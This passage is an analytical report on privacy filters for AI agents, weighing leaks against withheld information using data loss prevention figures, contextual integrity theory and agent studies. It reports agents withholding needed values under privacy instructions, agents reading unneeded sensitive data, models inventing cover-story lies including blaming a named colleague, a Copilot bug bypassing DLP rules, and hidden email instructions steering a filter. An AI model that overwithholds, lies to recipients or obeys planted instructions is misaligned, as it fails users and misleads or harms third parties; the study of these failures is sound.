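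Some leaks can be contained, however. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance on EU data protection law, an organisation need not inform the people affected if it acted immediately and made serious harm unlikely, for example by reaching the person who had accessed the data before they could use it. It also need not inform them if strong encryption made the data unreadable. A user can also change a leaked password, though not a leaked diagnosis. *L* is therefore lower for items that a person can replace, if somebody notices the leak in time. In IBM's 2026 study, organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach.

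The other half of the argument is that a filter can release a withheld item later. That helps only if someone knows the item exists and it is still useful by then. Both conditions can fail when a person is in danger. The Southport Inquiry (2026) examined how several British public agencies had dealt with a teenager before he murdered three girls and injured other people at a dance class in July 2024. It found that the agencies often shared information poorly, and that details about the risk he posed were lost or diluted over time even within a single agency. In October 2019, for instance, information was available that he intended to use a knife he had been taking to school, but the county council did not effectively receive it until after he had attacked someone at the school that December.

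The inquiry called poor information sharing a "critical factor" in the agencies' failure to appreciate the risk. It gave even more weight to the failure of any agency to take responsibility for that risk, so better sharing alone might not have prevented the murders. People also made the decisions without any permission filter. But the case shows why *W* can't be treated as small and recoverable in child protection. Each agency that lacks a warning may misjudge the next incident, and releasing the warning years later can't undo any resulting harm.

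Data protection law does not require such caution. Paul Arnold, interim chief executive of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explained this to a separate inquiry into fatal attacks in Nottingham. *First Statement of Paul Arnold MBE* (Arnold, 2026) lists the belief that organisations cannot share personal data in an emergency among the myths the regulator has tried to correct. The regulator's guidance assures people who work with children that sharing necessary information with an appropriate authority to protect a child never breaks the law. Yet the regulator has found that universities sometimes hesitate to share students' data in emergencies and cite data protection as the reason. A filter that learned from such decisions would probably learn the same hesitation.

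### Why under-sharing leaves few records

A user notices a failed booking more easily than a leak, but leaks are usually easier to find in an organisation's records. Under EU law, an organisation must report a data breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must also inform the people affected if the risk is high. It has no such duty when a filter withholds an insurance number. If the user gives up and phones the clinic, the organisation may never learn that the filter made a mistake.

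Enforcement draws attention to leaks as well. The cases Arnold describes include a database of alleged gang members that London police shared too widely, and data that Northern Ireland's police unlawfully shared with the US Department of Homeland Security. The Commissioner recorded a video telling people not to fear action over data they share in good faith to protect children, but it had only about 3,300 views. An official who knows these cases could easily conclude that withholding is safer for their career, even when the law allows sharing.

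Harm from withheld information tends to be recorded only when it is bad enough for a public inquiry. An organisation that relies on its incident log will therefore find many leaks and almost no withheld items. Suppose *L* is 100 and *W* is really 5, but the organisation sees only a fifth of the harm from withholding and sets *W* at 1. Its sharing threshold falls from 4.8% to 1%, so the filter wrongly withholds every item with a risk between those two figures.

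The records can also distort *L*, but in either direction. Serious leaks are more likely to be discovered than trivial ones, which raises the average, while leaving out data subjects' losses lowers it.

An organisation can measure *W* directly using the method of Cheong and colleagues. It runs a sample of tasks twice, with and without the withheld item, in a test system that sends nothing to outsiders. It then compares how many tasks fail, how long they take and how often the agent invents a value. This test covers routine tasks well but will almost never include an emergency, so the organisation has to estimate *W* for emergencies separately.

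## What has data loss prevention shown about false alarms and misses?

Leaks make up a small share of the messages a company sends, so even accurate data loss prevention (DLP) software can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Few companies have enough staff to check every alarm. The software also misses leaks because it mostly checks a message's content and has little information about why someone is sending it. An agent's permission filter can use the same range of responses as DLP, but it also has to assess purpose, and a much higher proportion of the items it checks are probably inappropriate to share.

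A false alarm is a harmless transfer that the software flags, and a miss is a leak that it does not flag. Every miss is over-sharing, but a false alarm leads to under-sharing only if the software stops the transfer or the sender gives up.

### How the software recognises sensitive data

The simplest method is to search for patterns, such as the format of a passport number. A rule for credit cards might look for any 16 digits in a row. Order numbers can also have 16 digits, so many products add a checksum test called the Luhn formula. It doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. Only one random number in ten passes, so the test removes about 90% of accidental matches. But a sample card number in a training manual can pass just as a customer's number does.

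Exact matching flags a message only if it contains an entry from the company's own records, such as a customer's account number. The software checks messages against a coded copy of those records. This produces few accidental matches but misses customers who joined after the copy was last updated. Document fingerprinting turns overlapping passages of a confidential document into short codes and looks for those codes in outgoing files. It can catch a single copied paragraph but will usually miss a paraphrase.

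Classifiers learn from examples what a contract or source code looks like, so they can recognise a document that nobody has registered. Forcepoint's *Machine Learning* (2019), a manual for one DLP product, warns that these classifiers may produce both false alarms and misses.

All these methods have trouble with context. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes how a payments company screens prompts to outside AI models, notes that whether a date or a number is sensitive often depends on the sentence around it. The company combines pattern rules with a trained model that uses the surrounding text, and accepts that this reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out. A confidential paragraph about a merger, for example, might not trigger any rule, according to TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era*.

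### From logging to blocking

According to the University of Exeter's *What is classed as sensitive data?*, the DLP tool in Microsoft 365 logs each match and may also warn the sender or block the transfer. Other common responses are letting the sender override a block by giving a reason and quarantining the message until someone reviews it. Each response affects false alarms and misses differently.

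| Response | If the transfer is a leak | If the transfer is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It goes out, but staff can find it later | It goes out without delay |
| Warn | It goes out unless the sender reconsiders | The sender loses a moment and may give up |
| Override with a reason | It goes out if the sender insists, and a record remains | The sender has to type an explanation |
| Quarantine | It goes out only if a reviewer releases it | It arrives late, or never if the reviewer refuses |
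| Block | It does not go out by this route | The recipient never gets it |

None of these responses stops a leak that the software fails to recognise.

Warnings seem to change what people do. Forcepoint's *Fortune 100 Telecommunications Provider*, a vendor's account of one customer, reports a 34% drop in the movement of sensitive data when pop-ups encouraged employees to reconsider. Some of that drop may be under-sharing, since employees with a legitimate reason to move the data can also give up when they see a warning.

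A company can also change an item instead of blocking it. The payments company can mask sensitive values, or replace each one with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the reply. Masking can stop the model from doing its task, because it cannot apply an age rule to a masked date of birth. A substitute keeps the format, but a made-up date of birth could still lead the model to misjudge whether someone meets an age limit.

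### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company sends 100,000 messages a day and 1 in 1,000 is a real leak. Its software detects 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It will catch 95 of the 100 leaks and raise 999 false alarms, or about ten for each leak it catches. Detecting every leak would barely change this ratio. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring the ratio down to about one to one.

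A false alarm rate as low as 1% can still produce 999 false alarms a day. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, describe an early evaluation of intrusion detectors that counted false alarms per day for this reason. Its designers wanted to show how much of analysts' time false alarms take up, and judged that hundreds a day make a system almost unusable even if it detects attacks well.

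Blocking flagged messages can be worthwhile even with ten false alarms for each true one. If a leak costs 100 units and withholding a harmless message costs 5, as before, the sharing threshold is 4.8%. A flagged message in this example has an 8.7% chance of being a leak, which is above the threshold, so the software should block it. Blocking every flagged message costs 5,495 units a day, with 4,995 for the harmless messages and 500 for the five leaks that the software misses. Without the software, the 100 leaks would cost 10,000.

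Investigating each alert thoroughly could be worse than blocking the message unread. Prophet Security's *Why Most DLP Alerts Go Uninvestigated* (2026) estimates that an ambiguous case can easily take 30 to 60 minutes, though the company sells AI tools for this work. If ten minutes of somebody's time counts as a loss of 5 units, a 30-minute investigation loses 15. Blocking the flagged message unread loses about 4.6 units on average, and letting it go loses 8.7. A two-minute question to the sender loses only 1 unit, so asking is better than blocking or letting the message go if the sender stops more than about 60% of the leaks and lets the harmless messages through.

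### Alerts at a telecommunications company

The ratio in this example is close to what Faiz and colleagues found in past email incidents that a telecommunications company's DLP system had flagged. According to Prophet Security, 852 of the 8,117 incidents were data loss and 7,265 were not, which is about 8.5 false alarms for each true one.

The researchers trained two kinds of model to tell the incidents apart. A decision tree classifies an incident through a series of simple tests, and a random forest combines the results of many such trees. The random forest did better, with about 95% of its predictions correct and an average true positive rate of 90%. A model that labelled every incident harmless would be right 89.5% of the time, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. If the 90% is the share of real losses that the model detected, it missed about 85 of them. Combined with the 95%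 accuracy, that would leave analysts with about 1,090 alerts to read instead of 8,117, and about 70% of the remaining alerts would be real losses.

A company that closed all the other alerts automatically would never find the 85. Faiz and colleagues instead present their model as a way to prioritise real losses, with an explanation a person can follow. If analysts keep working down the list, they will still find a real loss with a low score, but later.

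The records cannot show how many leaks the DLP system missed, because they contain only messages it flagged. Misdirected emails are probably among the leaks it missed. *Data Loss Risk*, a magazine from the security vendor Proofpoint, says they are the most common cyber incident that organisations report to the UK regulator under EU-style data protection law, and that standard rule-based tools do not usually flag them. The content of such an email may be entirely proper for the intended recipient.

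### Surveys and who paid for them

Security staff elsewhere report similar trouble, although much of the evidence comes from companies that sell solutions. The analyst firm Enterprise Strategy Group surveyed 370 IT and security professionals for *Reinventing Data Loss Prevention* (2025). Of these, 92% considered it important to reduce DLP alert noise, 72% found their DLP tools challenging to run, and about half had lost sensitive data at least once in the past year. TechTarget discloses that the firm's analysts have business relationships with technology vendors.

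The same firm surveyed 100 senior decision-makers for a report it released with MIND (2025), which sells DLP software. Respondents said that 47% of the alerts their staff inspected within a day were false. That rate is much lower than the telecommunications company's, but it comes from managers' answers rather than labelled incidents, and staff may inspect the most suspicious alerts first.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 433 professionals, sponsored by the DLP vendor Jazz. Only 16% of those who had experienced data loss said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before data left the organisation. This figure probably understates the share of leaks that DLP stops, because people asked about their worst data loss will tend to remember one that got through.

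False alarms can also cause misses later, because people may disable or bypass a rule that blocks too much. Cyberhaven's *2025 DLP Disconnect Report* (2025), another vendor's survey, describes organisations that disable protection to avoid inconveniencing users. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said employees were always trying to bypass their DLP.

### Language models as detectors

Language models are candidates for DLP because they can take context into account. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) had a model check each prompt before it reached a coding agent. The company writes its policy in ordinary language, with 12 examples, and the model labels each prompt "allow", "block" or "review". On 927 invented prompts, it stopped 96.5% of the ones it should have and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. Seven of the 17 false alarms were questions about procedures, such as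 how to replace access keys. Five of the 13 misses referred to a secret without stating it, as in "use the prod key from vault".

About 40% of the test prompts were leaks that the filter should have stopped. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were a leak, about 3.1% of flagged prompts would be leaks and the rest would be false alarms. That is below the 4.8% threshold at which blocking starts to do more good than harm, so blocking flagged prompts would be worse than having no filter.

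Park and colleagues also tested the same policy in JSON, a structured data format. This version stopped only 92.7% of the prompts it should have stopped, but it wrongly blocked just 1.3% of the harmless ones. At 1 leak in 1,000 prompts, its errors would add up to about 7,200 units per 100,000 prompts, compared with about 15,300 for the ordinary-language version and 10,000 for no filter. The ordinary-language version becomes better than no filter when leaks reach about 1 in 640 prompts, and better than the JSON version only when they reach about 1 in 46. A company therefore needs to estimate how often its staff paste in secrets before it can tell which version is better.

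The choice of model also affects both error rates. With the ordinary-language policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86.4% of the prompts it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 1.8% of the harmless ones, while Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1% and wrongly blocked 14.7%. Both are small, older models, so current ones may do better.

A language model can also sort alerts raised by other software, and researchers have tested this on general security alerts, which mostly concern attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model filtered out false alarms effectively but also dismissed a third of the real attacks, and cover stories could influence its verdicts. The system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier approach, and left people 18.4% of the alerts to investigate. But nearly a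 fifth of the alerts in one of its test sets were real attacks, which is a far easier mix to sort than one leak in 1,000 messages.

### When Copilot read confidential emails

DLP rules can also control what a workplace assistant reads. In Microsoft 365, a company can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule that keeps anything with this label from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an administrator's account, describes a test where the rule worked. The administrator sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

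In early 2026 such rules failed at some organisations. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential despite DLP policies. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft confirmed it in February. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the failure to a code error that affected users' Sent Items and Drafts folders.

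Microsoft replied that nobody had seen data they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). That limits the harm, but the rule still has a purpose. A company may trust an employee with a confidential draft and still want to keep it from an assistant, because the assistant could copy a sentence from it into a message to a customer.

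These emails were labelled correctly and the rule was correct, but Copilot did not apply the rule to two folders. A filter's error rate on a test set would not predict a fault like this. To catch one, a company has to check the live system, for instance by putting a labelled test email in every folder and regularly asking the assistant about it. It should also check each app. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, labelled content excluded from Copilot in some Office apps remains available to it elsewhere, such as in Teams.

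Microsoft has notified administrators that Copilot will show users a message when a DLP policy has restricted its access to some content. This should make withholding less harmful, because a user who knows something is missing can look for it elsewhere.

### What carries over to agents

An agent's filter can use DLP's graded responses almost unchanged. It can begin by only logging what it would have withheld, so that its owner can count the false alarms before they obstruct anyone. The base-rate arithmetic also applies, but misses may be a bigger problem than false alarms. A filter that selects items from a whole mailbox for one clinic booking should withhold nearly all of them. Even if only half of 1,000 items are inappropriate to share, a filter that detects 95% of those and wrongly withholds 1% of the others leaks 25 items and makes 5 false alarms.

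DLP's detection methods carry over less well to AI agents. Fingerprinting relies on copied wording, but an agent usually summarises or rewrites what it has read. Pattern rules match text in a fixed format, so they miss a sentence about a relative's diagnosis.

In data loss prevention (DLP), a person usually judges the purpose of a transfer. *On Data Leakage Prevention and Machine Learning* (Domnik and Holland, 2022) describes how an analyst classifies the data, determines the context of the transfer and then decides whether it was legitimate. Prophet Security gives the example of an employee sending an attachment to a personal email account. The attachment could be the employee's own payslip or a spreadsheet of customers, and it deserves a closer look if the employee has just resigned.

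Someone who sends a flagged email can often explain it because they chose the recipient and wrote the text. An agent's user may first see the recipient and the text in the warning. The filter therefore needs its own way to determine what the task calls for and who should receive the data.

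## How can a filter tell what a task calls for?

A filter can compare each transfer of information with the norms of its setting. Language models recognise sensitive documents fairly well but are poor at deciding who should receive them, so people should write the rules on who may receive what. Within those rules, a model can select the information the task needs. It can often send only part of an item, such as a city instead of a street address.

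### Five things to check

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) sets out the theory behind the earlier clinic example. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives an example from medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a norm by five parameters: sender, recipient, data subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, for instance in confidence, with consent, for sale or because a law requires it.

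Suppose an assistant tells a clinic in confidence about its user's symptoms. This follows the norms of healthcare, but changing any one parameter can turn it into a breach.

| Parameter changed | New flow | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's employer tells the clinic about the symptoms | The employer has no part in the user's treatment |
| Recipient | The assistant tells the user's employer | The user could lose a promotion |
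| Data subject | The assistant tells the clinic about a colleague's symptoms | The colleague is not the patient |
| Information type | The assistant tells the clinic the user's salary | The treatment does not depend on it |
| Transmission principle | The assistant accepts terms that let the clinic sell the information | Patients tell clinics about symptoms in confidence |

A rule based on sensitivity alone fails because it checks only one of Nissenbaum's five parameters. Nissenbaum allows some shortcuts in narrow settings. For example, a healthcare system can usually assume that the data subject is the patient. An assistant with access to a whole mailbox cannot assume this, because a diagnosis it finds there may be a relative's.

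The theory does not treat withholding as the safe choice. Sending an insurance number to the clinic is an appropriate flow, so withholding it protects nobody's privacy. Data minimisation is a different test, under which the clinic should receive only what the booking needs. A filter for a particular task has to apply both, since a clinic may properly receive a patient's full medical history but does not need it to book a routine appointment.

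In the labels that Bagdasarian and colleagues used to test AirGapAgent, whether data was appropriate to share depended largely on the task. The labels covered 26 kinds of personal data and eight tasks. Under the main instruction, six kinds, including religious beliefs and driving licence numbers, were never appropriate to share, and none was always appropriate. The labels for a doctor's appointment and a request for film recommendations matched on only 8 of the 26 kinds, so a fixed list of sensitive data would be wrong at least 18 times across those two tasks.

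### Choosing the data before the conversation

AirGapAgent, the two-model design from 2024, leaves these judgements to a language model. This model, the minimiser, decides whether each field of the user's data is appropriate to reveal for the task and writes down its reasons. It then uses those reasons to choose which fields to copy to the model that talks to outsiders. If a doctor's office asks for a field that was not copied, such as details of the patient's lifestyle, the user may approve that one field.

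When outsiders asked ordinary questions, the minimiser raised the share of private data that a Gemini Ultra agent protected from 94.4% to 97.2%, but lowered the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly from 98.9% to 88.7%. If a leak does 100 units of harm and withholding an appropriate answer does 5, the minimiser prevents 280 units of harm per 100 inappropriate questions and causes 51 per 100 appropriate ones. It is worth using unless appropriate questions outnumber inappropriate ones by more than about 5.5 to 1. If outsiders try to manipulate the agent, it is worth using at almost any ratio.

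The minimiser also needs a specific task. When it received only a broad area, such as "health" or "recommendations", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. Protection stayed at 100% for the doctor's appointment but fell from 99.7% to 56.7% for booking a flu vaccine. A filter that receives a vague request should probably ask the user one question about the task before it selects any data, which is less work for the user than answering a question about each item.

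These figures come from old models and tidy lists of invented data, which are easier to sort than a real mailbox. Gemini Ultra had an advantage because it wrote the labels, although the researchers checked them. One label allowed an agent to reveal holiday preferences in a job interview, on the grounds that the employer might need them to schedule shifts.

### Rules that people write in advance

The minimiser decides afresh what is appropriate for each task, so its decisions can vary. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) replaces this judgement with a gate, written in ordinary code, between an assistant and an organisation's documents. Someone with authority labels each document in advance with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. When a member of staff asks the assistant a question, the gate checks their role. If a document is about an individual, the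 gate also checks whether the staff member is assigned to that individual, so a nurse cannot open the chart of another nurse's patient. The gate reads neither the document nor the request, so no wording can change its decision.

The researchers tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 possible requesters, which gives 2,520 combinations. When a person wrote the labels, the gate followed the policy every time. The researchers then had language models write the labels. The last column of the table uses the running example's costs of 100 units for a leak and 5 for a withheld item.

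| Model that wrote the labels | Sensitivity correct | List of roles correct | Over-shared | Under-shared | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 1,230 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 1,400 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 4,155 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 6,570 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of all the models at judging sensitivity and the worst at listing the permitted roles. The text of a therapy note is enough to identify it as sensitive, but the clinic decides which staff may see it, and that decision isn't recorded in the note.

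One person's labels served as the standard, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent, which such disagreements cannot explain. When they labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Thornton and colleagues also tested models on 214 cases from court rulings on US health privacy law, where the right answers did not depend on their own labels. The most accurate model got 87.8% right but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

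The gate doesn't account for the purpose of a request. If a doctor asks for a patient's blood type and the search also finds the patient's therapy notes, the gate will let the assistant read both. It sets an outer limit on what the assistant may see, so a separate mechanism has to select what the task needs.

### What agents read and what they reveal

Agents often make bad choices about which data to request. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks and defined in advance the least data each task required, counting an item as necessary only if the task would fail without it. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory results from a patient's record. It can request only those two fields or the whole record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address.

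All ten agents read sensitive data they did not need, even though nobody tried to trick them. A small Llama model did so in 7% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more unnecessary data. GPT-5.1 was an exception. It completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but read unnecessary data in only 21% of tasks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

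A test that checks only what an agent reveals would miss some unnecessary reading. After each task, the researchers asked the agent about a sensitive fact. In 6.6% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read data it did not need but did not reveal the sensitive fact in its work or when questioned. Conversely, in 13% of tasks on average, agents revealed the fact under questioning although the researchers had not detected any unnecessary reading. An organisation therefore has to measure reading and disclosure separately.

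Instructions to respect privacy reduced unnecessary reading only partly, from 21% to 12% of tasks for GPT-5.1 and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Confidentiality warnings inside the data were no more dependable. Five of the ten agents revealed more under questioning in tasks with such warnings than in the other tasks, although differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for a workflow set its limits with a privacy reviewer or a similar expert, and that the tools enforce them. For example, a tool could return only the two laboratory results, whatever the agent requests.

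### Sending part of an item

A filter can often send part of an item or a changed version of it, as with the free slots in the calendar. Suppose an assistant is about to give a clinic the patient's home address.

| Method | What the clinic receives | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | Nothing | The clinic has no use for the address |
| Generalise | The name of the town | The clinic only checks whether the patient lives in its area |
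| Mask | A placeholder such as "[ADDRESS]" | The filter can put the real address into the reply |
| Substitute | A different, plausible address | The form checks the format and nobody uses the address |

Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, describe a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist. The agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer centre, although the city would be enough. Like ArguShield, their system works on individual fields in the agent's draft, but it can rewrite a field as well as withhold it, so here it would send "New York, NY".

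Across 307 tool calls by three models, the system lowered a score for unnecessary sensitive data by 81% to 92%, and every call remained valid. The score covers only data that the system recognised, so the true reduction is smaller. A valid call can still be useless. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to the end with simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. In the other four, which involved maps, the system had removed an address needed for the route.

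Even so, rewriting preserved far more tasks than blocking. A filter that blocked any call containing highly sensitive data for an outside service let only 3% of the test scenarios go ahead. Li and Xu chose scenarios full of such data, so a blocking filter would stop a smaller share of tasks in everyday use.

### How much can go before answers suffer

A strong model can often answer well without most of a user's personal details. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took prompts from real chatbot conversations and looked for the least personal detail each one needed to reveal. They began with a heavily censored version of each prompt and restored details step by step until another model judged the answer as good as the original. With GPT-5, they could remove 85.7% of the details and generalise another 8.6%, leaving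 5.7% unchanged. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, they had to leave 69.7% unchanged.

These figures apply better to a filter between a user and a chatbot than to one between an agent and a clinic, because the researchers put the missing details back into the answer before judging it. A chatbot can write a good letter for "[NAME]" and the filter can fill in the name afterwards, but a clinic needs the actual insurance number to look up a patient's cover.

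The search also compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the chatbot has to see everything first. A working filter has to predict what the chatbot will need. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to make this prediction directly, the models did poorly. They tended to generalise details, which often led them to over-share.

How much a detail matters depends on the task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time and had a model score the new answers. In requests to carry out a task, removing information about the user's relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. In personal conversations, removing health information lowered the score by 5.78 points. The points have no natural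 unit, so they can be used to compare how much details matter but not to estimate how many tasks would fail.

The effect of removing a statement also depends on the other statements in the prompt. If a prompt says that the user is a student, removing a sentence about studying hides little. But removing both a health condition and the interests or beliefs connected to it tends to do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, because the model loses the user's reasons along with the facts. A filter should therefore check the edited message as a whole.

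Replacing a fact with an invented one can be worse than removing it. When a request to carry out a task included health information, removing that information scored 14.04 points better than replacing it, because the replacement led the model to reason from a false premise. When the user wanted help with a financial problem, replacement did slightly better, since the model could still show the method using an invented amount.

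### Cover stories

Substitution appears more useful in messages to people. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, had seven models draft replies in 792 situations where the user had something to hide, such as wanting time off work for a job interview. A simulated recipient then asked two follow-up questions. Replies that substituted an invented explanation kept 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected replies, compared with 86.6% for replies that left the fact out. Vague replies lost the most privacy after the follow-up questions. The share of private facts that an observer could work out exactly rose by 11.8 percentage points for these replies, compared with 3.9 points for invented explanations.

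Xiao and colleagues rank substitution first, using a score that multiplies privacy by usefulness, but leaving the fact out leaked least for all seven models. On a scale where 1 means the observer worked out every private fact, leakage after the follow-up questions averaged 0.16 for leaving the fact out, 0.22 for substitution, 0.24 for generalising and 0.29 for no protection. If a full leak does 100 units of harm and a useless reply does 5, leaving the fact out does about 17 units of harm per message and substitution about 22. A user for whom leaks are that much worse should therefore prefer to leave the fact out, even though the reply is less helpful.

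An invented explanation is also a lie. Xiao and colleagues compare it to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session, which is vague but true. Their invented reply tells the manager that the employee is attending a training session. They would allow substitution only for facts about the user, and never where the recipient needs the truth, as in medicine or law. Yet in one of their examples, the model tells the user's partner that a different, named colleague was responsible for a confidentiality breach. The usefulness score does not account for what happens if the recipient discovers the lie. An agent should not send an invented fact to a person unless the user has approved that particular lie. Substitution avoids this problem if the filter restores the real value before anyone relies on it.

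### Whose norms the filter follows

All these methods assume that somebody knows what is appropriate. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, cites several critics who doubt that contextual integrity can determine this. James Rule argues that conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte warn that it can overlook the needs of vulnerable people. For example, most people readily give a delivery company their address, but doing so could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner.

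Diamantis adds that courts using the theory would come to favour companies that want data. A new practice often has no norms of its own, so a judge has to compare it with an older one, as scholars have compared search engines with public libraries. A company with good lawyers can argue for the comparison that suits it best, and also that the new flow of information serves the purpose of its context. The same problem arises with agents, because telling an assistant a secret could be like telling a secretary or like telling an advertising company. If an agent's provider writes the default norms, it can choose the comparison that gives it the most data.

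These objections weigh against letting a model or a provider decide alone, but they do not rule out a filter. Thornton and colleagues treat the norm as an input that an accountable person or body must supply. People will still disagree, but they can see who made the rule and change it. When people disagree about an item, a filter can also raise its estimate of the risk, which will often lead it to ask the user. A later section covers the separate problem of differences between users. Diamantis proposes no alternative and accepts that every other theory of privacy may be worse.

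An established norm can also be unjust. If employers in some industry routinely ask applicants whether they plan to have children, a filter that follows custom will supply the answer. Nissenbaum favours established norms at first, because they may reflect a settled compromise between many interests, but she also requires testing their legitimacy. This means examining the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness, and finally the purpose of the context. The question about children would probably fail on fairness, and the answer has little bearing on whether the applicant can do the job.

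The purpose of a context can also justify sharing data against the subject's wishes. Medical confidentiality serves healthcare because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same purpose can justify telling public health officials about a patient's infectious disease. Nissenbaum acknowledges the criticism that norms often persist because they suit powerful people, and hopes her test will expose such cases. A filter cannot run this test by itself, so whoever maintains its rules has to review them, preferably with some of the people whose data it handles.

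### A filter that reads everything

AirGapAgent's minimiser needs access to all of the user's data, so running it in the cloud exposes all of it to the cloud provider. Someone who breaks into the minimiser could also take far more data than a single conversation would have revealed.

One answer is to run the filter on the user's own device. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Veilmind-4B, to find sensitive statements in a prompt and to keep, remove or replace each one before the prompt leaves the device. It found 72.7% of the statements, close to the 77.4% found by the much larger model used to train it. Even in its stricter mode, 40.5% of sensitive statements remained in the prompt, though some of these were necessary for the request to make sense. Running the filter locally gives the user more control, but the filter is less capable.

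Privacy Conductor's gate avoids the problem differently, by reading only labels. Somebody still has to read each document to label it, but a clinic's staff already have access to its records. This approach suits an organisation better than a private person, who is unlikely to label thousands of old emails.

Keeping outsiders away from AirGapAgent's minimiser limits the remaining risk, but the design assumes that the user's data is trustworthy. A real mailbox contains a lot of text that outsiders wrote, and an email could contain a hidden instruction to include the user's medical records in every selection. A minimiser for a mailbox should therefore treat the emails as untrusted, with fixed prohibitions like those described earlier in case a hidden instruction still influences it.

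## How often do current filters leak or withhold too much?

In recent tests, permission filters removed between half and nine tenths of an agent's leaks. Most also withheld some useful information, though the amount varied widely with the filter and the model behind it. Even with a good filter, an agent that handles many sensitive tasks will probably leak something. The best filter depends on how much worse it is to leak an item than to withhold a useful one.

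### Checking each value before it leaves

ArguShield, the exit filter described earlier, checks each value's source, recipient and relevance to the task. It hides a value that clearly fails, such as one the model made up or one the recipient has no reason to receive, and sends a value without asking only if it passes all three checks. It asks the user about the rest, for example a phone number that a hotel could use but that the agent took from a stored profile.

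Fu and Fu tested the filter with four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half were "high-risk" tasks with stricter limits on who may receive what. The table gives averages over the four models. A silent release is a value that the agent sent without asking when it should have hidden it or asked first.

| Protection | Silent releases, standard tasks | Tasks completed, standard | Silent releases, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed, high-risk |
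|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 3.5% | 75% | 3.8% | 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 97% | 6% | 97% |

The instruction stopped nearly all leaks, but the agents also left out values that the tasks needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaked nothing on standard tasks, and its completion rate on them fell from 98% to 55%.

At the running example's costs of 100 units for a leak and 5 for a withheld item, the instruction is a better compromise than ArguShield. If each of 100 standard tasks contains one value to hold back, leaks and failed tasks cost about 900 units in total with ArguShield and about 475 with the instruction. ArguShield comes out ahead only if the average leak costs less than about 21 units.

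ArguShield's mistakes are concentrated on harmless data. On standard tasks, it silently released 55% of the preferences and scheduling details it should have held back, 7.5% of contact details and account identifiers, and 2.0% of medical, financial and similarly serious data. On high-risk tasks, the rate for medical, financial and similarly serious data was 0.9%.

### What kinds of error remain

Of ArguShield's remaining errors, 18% were leaks (values it should not have released), 43% were values it wrongly withheld, and 39% were needless questions. If a needless question counts as 1 unit of loss and every leak as 100, leaks make up 88% of the total loss. If the average leak counts as 10, they make up about 41%.

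The completion rates in the table assume that the user approves every question. When Fu and Fu simulated a user who refuses every question, the agents still completed 93% of tasks. When the user approved only the first question in each task, the agents completed 97%, the same as when the user approved every question, and the user approved about 41% fewer values.

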